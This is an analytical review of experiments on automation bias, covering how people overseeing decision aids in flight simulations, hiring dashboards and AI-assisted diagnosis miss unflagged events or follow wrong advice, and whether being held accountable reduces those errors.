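# How accountability changes the errors people make when they oversee automated decision aids

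## Decision aids, the two kinds of error, and what accountability means

A decision aid is a system that monitors, alerts or recommends while a person keeps the decision. Examples include cockpit warning displays, prescribing programs that warn doctors about a dangerous dose, and AI tools that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram. The overseer is the person who must check the aid and step in when it is wrong. The pair is meant to catch more than either would alone, and a good aid does usually improve performance. But since the early 1990s psychologists have found that people who work with an aid also make errors that people without one hardly ever make. They miss problems that the aid fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong.

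One proposed remedy is accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's conduct to someone who will judge it. People who may have to explain a decision later have a reason to check the instruments before making it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. Very few experiments on accountability involve automated aids. Wilkins (2019) found only two for a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, but missed at least one more, on pilots.

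### Errors of omission and commission

People show automation bias when they rely on an aid's output, or its silence, instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. The term became established through aviation research. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

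An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter clearly shows a different altitude from the one in the flight plan. An everyday example is a driver who changes lanes without looking over their shoulder because the blind-spot light in the mirror is off.

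A commission error means following wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app's instruction to turn into a closed road, despite the barrier sign. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

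Either error counts as automation bias only if the overseer could have found the contradicting information. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction and has no other source to consult is not showing automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases where an overseer could find the evidence only with unreasonable effort, because of an impossible workload or a badly designed display. It is also unfair to hold overseers accountable for checks they had no time to make.

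Verification means comparing the aid's output with independent information before acting. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Policy writers often use "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, as in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This looser usage does little harm, but it tends to leave out the omission error, where there is no advice to accept. Under-reliance matters because any measure that makes overseers more suspicious could also lead them to overrule an aid that was right, and merely replacing one error with the other would achieve little.

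### Why people lean on the aid

Researchers usually explain automation bias in one of three ways. The simplest is that watching instruments takes effort, and people can avoid it by relying on an aid that is nearly always right. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago who led much of the early research, told the trade publication Aviation Today in 2000 that people like to take short cuts. On this view, the overseer stops watching the instruments without having any special faith in the aid.

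Another explanation is that people believe the machine has superior judgement. In a 2002 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, most participants expected an automated aid to substantially outperform a human assistant. The same survey describes a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, in which players of a game saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Among players who had privately judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled "AI". The same kind of advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

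The remaining explanation is that people share responsibility with the aid as they would with a colleague. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation*, Skitka's final report of a research programme for NASA's Ames Research Center, cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Overseers who treat the aid as a member of the team could slacken in the same way. In Skitka's own data, participants who felt able to shift responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds.

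These explanations can all be true at once, but they differ about what the overseer does with contradicting evidence. Someone who is saving effort never looks at it, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. Someone who thinks the machine knows better may look at the evidence, understand it and still side with the machine, which they call strong automation bias.

There is evidence for both the weak and the strong form. The weak form appeared in a 2017 experiment with simulated prescribing software. The 120 final-year medical students made more errors of omission and commission when the software's advice was wrong than when they had no software, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share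 of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The experts dropped their own view for the AI's in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all the assisted estimates, it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

The pathologists may have been acting sensibly, since an expert who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the system do well has good grounds to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when reliance exceeds the system's real ability, whatever the user's confidence. This seems right as a definition, and the deference did more harm than good, with 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones. But any one pathologist may still have decided reasonably given what they knew at the time, and a supervisor asking for a justification would want to know whether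 they had.

The explanations also have different implications for accountability. If people rely on the aid to save effort, having to justify their decisions should help, because it gives them a reason to look. If they rely on it because they believe the machine knows better, having to justify their decisions might do nothing, since "the system recommended it" can sound like a good answer. It might even make matters worse. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find software for predicting reoffending especially reliable but preferred to use it anyway, because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, because the judges and lawyers were protecting themselves rather than over-trusting the software.

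### The W/PANES flight task

Much of the early laboratory evidence comes from one computer task, which Skitka's group also used for its main experiment on accountability. The software, called W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), came from NASA Ames in 1989. It gives people with no flying experience a rough version of the monitoring and tracking that airline pilots do.

The screen has four quadrants. At the top right, a circle drifts and the participant uses a joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This tracking task is continuous and takes more steady attention than any other. At the bottom right, a pink square representing the aircraft crosses a map. Whenever it reaches a red or blue triangle, called a waypoint, the participant has to press the matching button, as if radioing a position to the ground. At the bottom left are the gauges. If one enters its red zone,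 the participant presses the button for that gauge; if three enter their red zones together, the participant presses a reset button. If the participant doesn't respond, a gauge returns to normal after ten seconds.

The Automated Monitoring Aid, in the top left quadrant, announces events and recommends a response. It is a decision aid because the participant still has to press every button. The participant can easily check whether an announcement is right by glancing at the gauges and the map, which are on the same screen. Doing so means looking away from the tracking task, so the participant is roughly in the position of a pilot with several things to do at once.

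### What the aid gained and what it cost

People miss things through boredom or overload even when they have no aid, so researchers had to show that the aid was causing errors before they could ask whether accountability reduces automation bias. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames tested whether the aid was causing errors in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's NASA report describes in full.

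Eighty undergraduates worked through eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each, after two practice runs with feedback. Half had the monitoring aid and half had only the gauges and the map. The trials included 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told participants that the aid could miss events or give faulty information and that the other instruments were always accurate, so it was clear that participants should follow the instruments when the two conflicted.

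Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. If anything, the scoring favored the group with the aid, because Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as a sign that the participant had noticed something. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Only one participant followed none of them, and 46% followed at least five.

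The discussion in the NASA report wrongly gives accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65% for participants with the aid. The mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. Aviation Today's account of the published paper gives an error rate of 41% on these events, which agrees with the mean. The 65% is probably the commission error rate (3.92 out of six) put in the wrong place.

Skitka reports that the group with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it.

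| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 | +11.18 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 | +4.99 |

So the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled well (11.18 divided by 88) and removed about 0.52 for each one it handled badly (6.19 divided by 12). It took roughly four successes to offset one failure. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the net gain per event is 0.127(1 − *p*) − 0.516*p*. This reaches zero when *p* is about 0.20, so at these rates an aid that failed on a fifth of events would be no better than no aid.

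The break-even point also depends on how the aid fails. It would be about 25% if the aid's only failures were missed events, and nearer 16% if they were wrong directives, because participants followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events.

This calculation treats all events as equally important, which they are not in a cockpit. It also assumes that people would keep behaving the same way as the aid got worse. They might well learn to distrust it, which would reduce the losses on events where it failed and some of the gains on events where it worked. The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, and they met a failure of the aid about every five and a half minutes. Professional overseers may go months without seeing one. The experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause errors of omission, since the two groups faced identical events,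 but it does not establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Participants with the aid underrated it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. Together, those guesses imply that it failed on around a third of events, well past the break-even point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people followed the aid because they thought it infallible. It fits better with the idea that they were not looking at the gauges.

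But the effort explanation also has a problem. The two groups rated the task as equally hard and said they had tried equally hard, and the group with the aid tracked no better with the joystick. If the aid was saving them effort, they didn't notice it or use that effort to improve their tracking. The ratings came from a questionnaire at the end of the session, so they are weak evidence of where anyone's attention was at a given moment.

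### Accountability, responsibility and the feeling of being answerable

It is useful here to distinguish accountability from responsibility, although the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech and some researchers use them interchangeably. Wilkins, following Bivins, treats a responsibility as an obligation fixed in advance and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. A pilot is responsible for watching the altimeter on every flight, but is accountable for it only where someone might ask afterwards what the altimeter showed and why nobody acted. An organisation can therefore give an overseer full responsibility in writing but create almost no accountability, if everyone knows that nobody will ever ask for an explanation.

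According to Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability in organisations, an accountable person believes that an audience may evaluate their decision, that they may have to explain it, and that a reward or penalty depends on the result. The evaluation need never happen, because believing that it might is enough. The audience is usually someone else, though Hall and colleagues allow that people can also be their own audience.

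External accountability is imposed by another party, such as an experimenter, an employer or a regulator. Felt accountability, which some researchers call internal or internalized accountability, is a person's own sense of being answerable, whether or not anyone has demanded it. Either can exist without the other. An overseer may sign a form accepting accountability for every decision and soon forget about it, while a colleague who has signed nothing may check every alert out of professional pride. Hall and colleagues follow a tradition in psychology that treats accountability as a state of mind, on the grounds that people act on the demands they perceive rather than the rules that formally apply to them.

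Experimenters can assign external accountability at random, and so learn what it causes, but they do not have the same control over how accountable people feel. Mosier and colleagues found early on that the accountability demands they imposed on pilots had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability made fewer errors.

### How demands for an account differ

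An instruction to hold the overseer accountable needs to specify who will question the overseer, what they will ask about, and when the overseer will find out that they will be questioned.

The person asking might be a supervisor, a neutral expert, a member of a rival team or a court, and the overseer may or may not know what that person wants to hear. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter on how managers design accountability systems, add that small changes in wording can change the kind of encounter people expect. "You will be required to explain" is an order, unlike "we ask that you explain", and an invitation to help someone understand a decision is friendlier than an instruction to defend it. Any experiment on accountability therefore tests only one version of it, with a particular asker and tone.

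The main distinction in what people must account for is between process and outcome. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, while outcome accountability means having to answer for its result, whatever the method. An overseer who checked the gauges properly and made a reasonable call but was unlucky would pass a process review and fail an outcome review. The reverse would be true of an overseer who ignored the gauges and was lucky. Patil and colleagues note that most real systems mix the two in varying proportions.

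A demand for accountability can also cover only one part of the job. The five-group experiment that introduced accountability into the W/PANES task varied whether students had to answer for tracking, speed of response, accuracy or overall performance.

The last of the three is timing, which is whether overseers learn before or after deciding that they will have to explain their decision. If they know beforehand, they can still check the gauges, but after the decision they can only work on the explanation.

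## Answering for accuracy: the five-group student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the five-group experiment in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*. They already knew that students with a monitoring aid miss events it fails to announce and follow most of its wrong directives. They tested whether students would make fewer of these errors if they expected to justify themselves afterwards, and whether the effect depended on what they had to justify.

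Each of the 181 undergraduates flew five trials of the W/PANES task with the aid. The experimenters told one group that nobody was recording its performance. The other four groups expected an interview after the session. One would have to justify its overall performance, another its accuracy on the automated tasks, another its response speed, and another how well it had tracked the moving circle with the joystick. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 36 members.

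The students could check the aid on a second monitor, and the experimenters counted how often they did. The earlier experiment did not record whether students looked at the gauges, so the researchers could only guess from the students' errors.

### Errors and checks

The groups held accountable for accuracy or for overall performance checked the aid more and made fewer errors of both kinds than the other three groups. The groups held accountable for speed or for tracking checked it less than the group that was not held accountable for anything.

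| What students expected to justify | Omission and commission errors | Checks on the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer than the three groups below | More than the unaccountable group |
| Accuracy on the automated tasks | Fewer than the three groups below | More than the unaccountable group |
| Nothing (performance not recorded) | More than the two groups above | In between |
| Response speed | More than the top two groups | Fewer than the unaccountable group |
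| Tracking | More than the top two groups | Fewer than the unaccountable group |

Goddard, who reviewed 74 studies of people using automated aids for a thesis at City University London, reports that the reductions in both kinds of error were statistically significant. But neither Goddard's summary nor the paper's abstract gives group means, so readers can't tell from them how large the reductions were.

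Goddard also reports no significant differences in response time or tracking, so the students who checked more do not seem to have responded later or steered worse. If the same is true across all five groups, the students who expected to answer for speed or for tracking checked less without doing detectably better on the measure they were answering for. This is less certain, because Goddard treats the experiment as a simple comparison of high and low accountability.

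Wilkins, like Goddard, simplifies the design. Wilkins writes that earlier research had looked at whether accountable people behave differently, but not at whether accountability can direct their effort towards a particular goal. The five-group experiment did look at that, and the answer is arguably its most useful result. Four of the groups expected to justify themselves, but only two of those four improved. Someone who knows only the simplified version would miss this and conclude that accountability reduces automation bias.

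The experimenters' view of accountability may have encouraged the simple version. Wilkins quotes them describing accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complicated ways, which is the effect they hoped it would have. A student waiting to be interviewed about response speed is accountable in the ordinary sense, but is under no pressure to attend to more information and may be under pressure to attend to less.

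### What the experiment shows about speed

Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance reportedly made fewer errors than the other three groups. The reported results do not show how those three groups ranked among themselves, so they do not establish that students accountable for speed made more errors than students accountable for nothing. The speed group did, however, check less than the unaccountable group.

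Fewer checks would normally mean more errors, as they did for the medical students with the prescribing software. But the two are only loosely related, because a check can prevent an error only when the aid is wrong. The aid in the baseline experiment was usually right, so most checks would have confirmed its output, and a student could have skipped many of them without making more errors.

The groups were also rather small for this comparison. In another W/PANES experiment by the same team, the number of wrong directives that students followed, out of six, had a standard deviation of 1.88. With that spread and 36 students per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 1.88 × √(2/36), or about 0.44 errors. Two groups would have to differ by about 0.9 errors for the difference to be significant. So even if the speed group and the unaccountable group had not differed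 significantly, the speed group could still have been noticeably worse.

Nobody had told the students in the tracking group to hurry, but they also checked less, so haste cannot fully explain the drop. Both the speed and tracking groups had to defend something other than their decisions about the gauges and the map. I can safely conclude only that answering for speed reduced checking and brought none of the benefit of answering for accuracy.

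### Why accountability might reduce both errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of failing to take other information into account and believing that the aid had better judgement.

The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of event place different demands on the student. When the aid misses an event, no message prompts the student to look. The student can catch the event only by scanning the instruments regularly throughout the trial while also steering, and attention drifts. When the aid gives a wrong directive, a message appears, and one look at the right gauge would show that it was wrong. A student who follows the directive either did not look, or looked and sided with the aid anyway.

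According to Goddard, some students sided with the aid against their gauges, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Skitka reports that in the baseline experiment, every student with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and other instruments were fully accurate, and only three of the 40 said the same of the aid. Someone who believed the gauges were fully accurate and the aid was not, and who had just read the gauge, would have no reason to follow the aid. Perhaps the students deferred to it out of habit while they were busy, and gave a more considered opinion in the questionnaire. If so, "belief in superior judgement" overstates what happened, and it would be more accurate to say that they gave the aid the benefit of the doubt.

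The count of checks could help settle this if the experimenters matched the checks to individual directives. A student who checked during a wrong directive and still followed it must have misread or discounted the evidence, while a student who never checked did not have it. An interview about accuracy should mostly help the student who never checked. It would help the one who did only if the prospect of explaining the decision made them reconsider which source to believe.

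Another experiment that the team published in 2000, which Goddard also summarises, provides further evidence for treating the two errors separately. In it, 144 students did the W/PANES task alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. They told the rest that they could, and also taught them about the errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Some students in each condition also received prompts to verify.

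| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Could verify, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

The students who had learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either of the other groups. But neither the training nor the prompts affected how many unannounced events students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Learning about automation bias seems to have made students more suspicious of the aid's messages without making them any better at noticing events it didn't announce.

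Students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that they were warier of the aid's messages and also kept looking at the instruments when the aid gave no message. Their higher number of checks also suggests this.

### Effort, goals or accountability

The obvious weakness of the design is the unaccountable group. If you tell students who are working for course credit that nobody is recording what they do, some of them will stop trying. That alone could explain the difference between this group and the accuracy group, even if accountability did not improve the accuracy group's performance. The unaccountable group is also a poor stand-in for people doing ordinary work, because pilots and doctors who have never had to justify a decision to anyone still know that what they do matters and leaves a record.

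I would not put all of the result down to low effort, however, and the other groups show why.

The speed and tracking groups also expected an interview, so they had the same reason to take the session seriously as the accuracy group, yet they made more errors. The unaccountable students checked the aid more than the speed and tracking groups did, which they would be unlikely to do if they had given up on the task. Students also make these errors when no one has told them that their results do not count. In the experiment with pairs, they followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and in the baseline experiment they followed more.

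Another objection is that the accountable students also had a specific goal. When they learned that they would have to justify themselves, they also learned which part of the task mattered. People generally do better at something when they have a specific goal for it, whether or not anyone will question them later. Students who expected to justify their accuracy knew that they were supposed to be accurate, and that alone might have made them check.

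This objection is strongest for the comparison between the accuracy group and the speed and tracking groups, where the objection about effort is weakest, because all of these students expected an interview but had different goals. It is weaker for the overall-performance group, whose goal was very general. But "overall performance" includes responding correctly to gauges and waypoints, and the groups that did worse than this one had been told either that nothing counted or to focus on something else.

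Together, the two objections can explain the whole pattern of errors without accountability, even if no student cared about the interview. In this explanation, the unrecorded students did not try very hard, the speed and tracking groups tried hard at something else, and the remaining two groups tried hard at the things the experimenters were scoring.

The experiment with pairs gives some reason to doubt that simply telling people what to do is enough. Some students were told "You must verify", which is the behaviour that prevents these errors, and they faced no interview. They followed an average of 3.31 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify. That difference was not significant, and neither was the effect of the prompts. The team later gave similar training and prompts to airline pilots in a simulator, and Goddard reports no significant effect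 on the errors of two-person crews.

This evidence is only suggestive. With 32 individuals or pairs under each instruction, the gap of 0.53 between "must" and "could" is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.47. The instruction might have had no effect, or it might have prevented one error in every six opportunities. An instruction to verify also differs from a goal of being accurate, since students can comply by glancing at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

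The team's early conference reports also leave unclear who counted as accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described concurrent student and pilot experiments, and it also compared participants who felt accountable with those who did not. The student results in these reports look like an early account of the five-group experiment. If the researchers sorted students by how accountable they said they felt, the accountable category may have included more conscientious students, who would probably have checked more anyway. The 2000 paper's abstract attributes the improvement to "making participants accountable", which implies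 a comparison of the groups as the experimenters assigned them. Such a comparison is stronger evidence, so the 2000 paper should be given more weight than the earlier reports.

Wilkins points out that the researcher in past studies acted as an authority figure and was present during the session. This cannot easily explain why the accuracy group did better than the speed group, since both expected to face an interviewer, but it does limit how far the result generalizes. A student who will talk to the experimenter within the hour may take the prospect of being questioned more seriously than an employee whose decisions a distant department might review next year.

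Telling students that they would have to justify their accuracy reduced their errors on this task, compared with telling them that they would have to justify their speed. It is much less clear whether expecting to justify themselves made the difference, or only the mention of accuracy. This matters to employers because they can set a goal in one sentence, while interviews take up people's time for as long as the system is in use.

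### Control groups that would separate the explanations

In a better experiment, all students would know that their performance was being recorded, and the goal and the interview would vary independently. Some students would hear that accuracy on the automated tasks matters most, and the rest would hear nothing about priorities. Half of each group would expect an interview about the session, and the other half would know that their results were anonymous and that nobody would question them.

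The competing explanations predict different results for these four groups:

| Group (all recorded) | If being recorded is enough | If a goal is enough | If expecting to justify oneself is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, no interview | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors |
| Accuracy goal, no interview | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |
| No goal, interview | Few errors | Many errors | Few errors |
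| Accuracy goal, interview | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors |

The original experiment had a group similar to the last one, and its overall-performance group roughly matched the third. It had neither of the groups without an interview. Keeping the original unaccountable group as a fifth condition would also show how much being told "nobody is recording this" harms performance by itself. Wilkins's experiment cannot answer that question, because its control group was also told that nobody was collecting data.

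The group with an accuracy goal and no interview would be the most informative. If it made as few errors as the group with both, the interview would add nothing. If it made no fewer errors than the group with neither, the objection about goals would fail. Both could well matter, with people knowing where to look because of the goal and continuing to look because of the interview. In that case, the group with both should make fewer errors than either group with only one.

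The interview-only group would need careful handling because students who expect questions will guess what they will be asked about, and those who guess "accuracy" will in effect have set themselves an accuracy goal. The experimenters could ask students at the end what they had expected to explain, but the answers would be as open to doubt as any other self-report.

The same design could settle the question about speed by giving two groups a speed goal and only one of them an interview. If both groups checked equally little, the emphasis on speed would be responsible. If the students facing an interview checked less, having to answer for speed would be reducing their checking further.

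Such an experiment would need more students than the original. If scores varied as much as before, it would need about 55 students per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of one error in six between two groups, and about 220 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half an error.

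## Does the effect hold with other tasks and other aids?

The five-group experiment used one flight task and one aid, and the students held accountable expected to be interviewed. In later experiments, people had to answer for how they identified targets, shared hospital staff with a computer player, shortlisted job applicants or diagnosed patients. The results are mixed, and the experiments also differed in how they held people accountable. Some participants expected an interview, while others only read that the decision was their responsibility.

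### Identifying targets with an unreliable aid

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task and made some of them accountable. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others, so even the better aid was much less reliable than the one in the flight task. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than students with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

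Shah and Bliss take this to mean that accountability can offset the harm done by an unreliable aid. That may be right, but the gap could have closed either because accountable students made fewer errors with the unreliable aid or because they made more errors with the more reliable one. The sample was also small. If the students were split about equally among the four combinations of aid and accountability, each group had about 13, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two accountable groups.

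Wilkins says this experiment reduced errors of omission and commission, but the experiment's abstract mentions only identification errors as a whole. In combat, these include both firing on one's own side and failing to recognise an enemy. A soldier who distrusts the aid might make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

### Sharing staff with a software agent

Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would work without an authority figure in the room. The 41 participants (Wilkins analysed 40) played a 16-minute game in which each ran one hospital and a software agent ran another. Treating a patient earned one point and required a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Participants could give staff to the agent, which shared its own staff about as generously as they did. The two hospitals took turns being busy, switching every four minutes, so when a participant had idle staff,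 the agent usually needed them.

Half the participants read on a training slide that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive sat next to the computer to make this believable. The researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

Accountable participants shared staff 13.9 times on average, compared with 9.25 times for the others. Their partners treated more patients (57.95 against 53.2), but the accountable participants themselves treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). All three differences were significant. The combined score was higher with accountability, at 137.55 against 135.8, but this difference was not significant (*p* = .34). The prospect of an interview changed how people played, even with no authority figure present, but there is no good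 evidence that it made the two hospitals work better together.

Wilkins also found no significant difference on any of six workload ratings, or in how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions. If anything, the accountable group felt less prepared, scoring 5.55 out of 7 against 5.95. Wilkins suggests that participants who thought nobody was recording them may have felt confident because no data could contradict their account.

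*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) also describes 40 participants who shared resources with an AI agent, half of them expecting to justify their strategy. This is almost certainly the same experiment as in the thesis. Wilkins wrote the thesis under Erin Chiou's supervision, and the task, sample size, manipulation and pattern of results all match. The two works should therefore count as one study. The article adds one result, that accountable participants took longer to make decisions.

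The experiment provides little evidence about automation bias, because the agent neither gave advice nor raised alerts. Participants could only vary how generous they were, and someone who expects to defend a strategy to an expert may choose one that looks cooperative.

### Shortlisting job applicants

A hiring experiment came closer to the original question. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine they were human-resources professionals. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability.

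The researchers put three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages, so the software's record of time, clicks and pages visited is a fairly direct measure of verification.

Everyone received general information about the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Within each group, some participants saw an opening screen with a single matching score for each applicant,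 while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

| Instruction | Detailed applicant pages visited, first job | Chatbot transcripts visited, second job | Correct choices out of 5, first and second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 8.32 | 1.21 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.18 | 2.33 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.47 | 1.75 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

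The warning increased verification on some measures. For the first job, the warned group visited significantly more of the detailed pages than the group given only general information. For the second, the warned group visited more of the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot and spent more time on them. The responsibility instruction had no significant effect on any measure of verification, and neither it nor the warning significantly changed the number of correct choices.

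The level of aggregation made little difference. Participants who saw a single score spent less time on the opening screen, but they did not check the other pages any less or choose worse applicants. The effects of the instructions did not depend on which screen people saw.

The experiment does not show that the responsibility instruction had no effect, or that either instruction was more effective than the other. The responsibility group visited 2.15 more detailed pages than the group given general information, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.86 more pages. The warned group visited 4.71 more pages than the responsibility group, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.7, so it could be due to chance.

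Participants may also have done their extra checking on the wrong material, since the chatbot transcripts did not reveal any of the planted errors. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. But careful people may both open more pages and judge applicants better, and the warning increased the number of pages opened without detectably improving the choices. The task was also rather easy, and average scores above four out of five in every group left little room to improve.

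Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt responsible too. But in their questionnaire, the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, scoring 3.50 out of 5 against 2.64 for the control group. The software recorded no significant increase in checking, so the instruction seems to have changed how people explained their behaviour more than how they behaved.

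### Diagnosing patients with an AI adviser

Liu and Wu (2026) ran the most direct recent test in medicine, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, they saw the advice and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and could revise their answer if it differed from the model's.

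One group were told at the start that they bore full responsibility, and another that responsibility was equal. A third group, in a condition Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, were reminded of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed. The control group received none of these interventions.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
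|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. Equal responsibility significantly worsened the match between their confidence and their accuracy. It may also have made them less accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. The reminders at points of disagreement improved the match and raised accuracy by about one and a quarter correct diagnoses out of ten.

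The reminders may have worked without making physicians feel more accountable. They reached physicians when a second look was most useful, and a neutral message such as "your diagnosis differs from the AI's" might have worked equally well. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The reminders also could not help when the physician and the AI made the same mistake, because a physician whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case.

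The full-responsibility statement is also a weak test of having to explain oneself. Physicians were told who would bear the responsibility, but nobody was going to question them about their ten diagnoses. In the two experiments where a demand clearly changed behaviour, the flight task and Wilkins's hospital game, participants were told that a person would interview them. In the hiring experiment, participants were told only to expect some questions at the end, and the responsibility instruction had no detectable effect. An on-screen notice may therefore have less effect than the prospect of being questioned by a person, but with so few experiments this is only a pattern worth testing.

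There are related experiments in public administration and accounting, but neither of the two closest settles whether the effect holds with other tasks and aids. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a design that randomly assigns people to expect accountability before they decide. It addresses the problem that officials may follow an algorithm selectively, when its advice fits their stereotypes, which is different from automation bias. Their conference abstract gives the hypothesis and the design but no results.

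In the accounting paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare how much people rely on human and algorithmic advice in each kind of decision. They expect people to dwell more on an algorithm's imperfections in reporting decisions, which they treat as the setting with higher accountability. But the two kinds of decision differ in other ways too, so a difference in reliance would not isolate the effect of having to answer to someone.

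### Do participants with nothing at stake exaggerate the problem?

Most of these participants were students who lost nothing if they followed bad advice. If automation bias comes largely from not caring about the outcome, holding participants accountable in the laboratory may only give them a motive that people at work already have.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for this. It compares studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, on matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much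 weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

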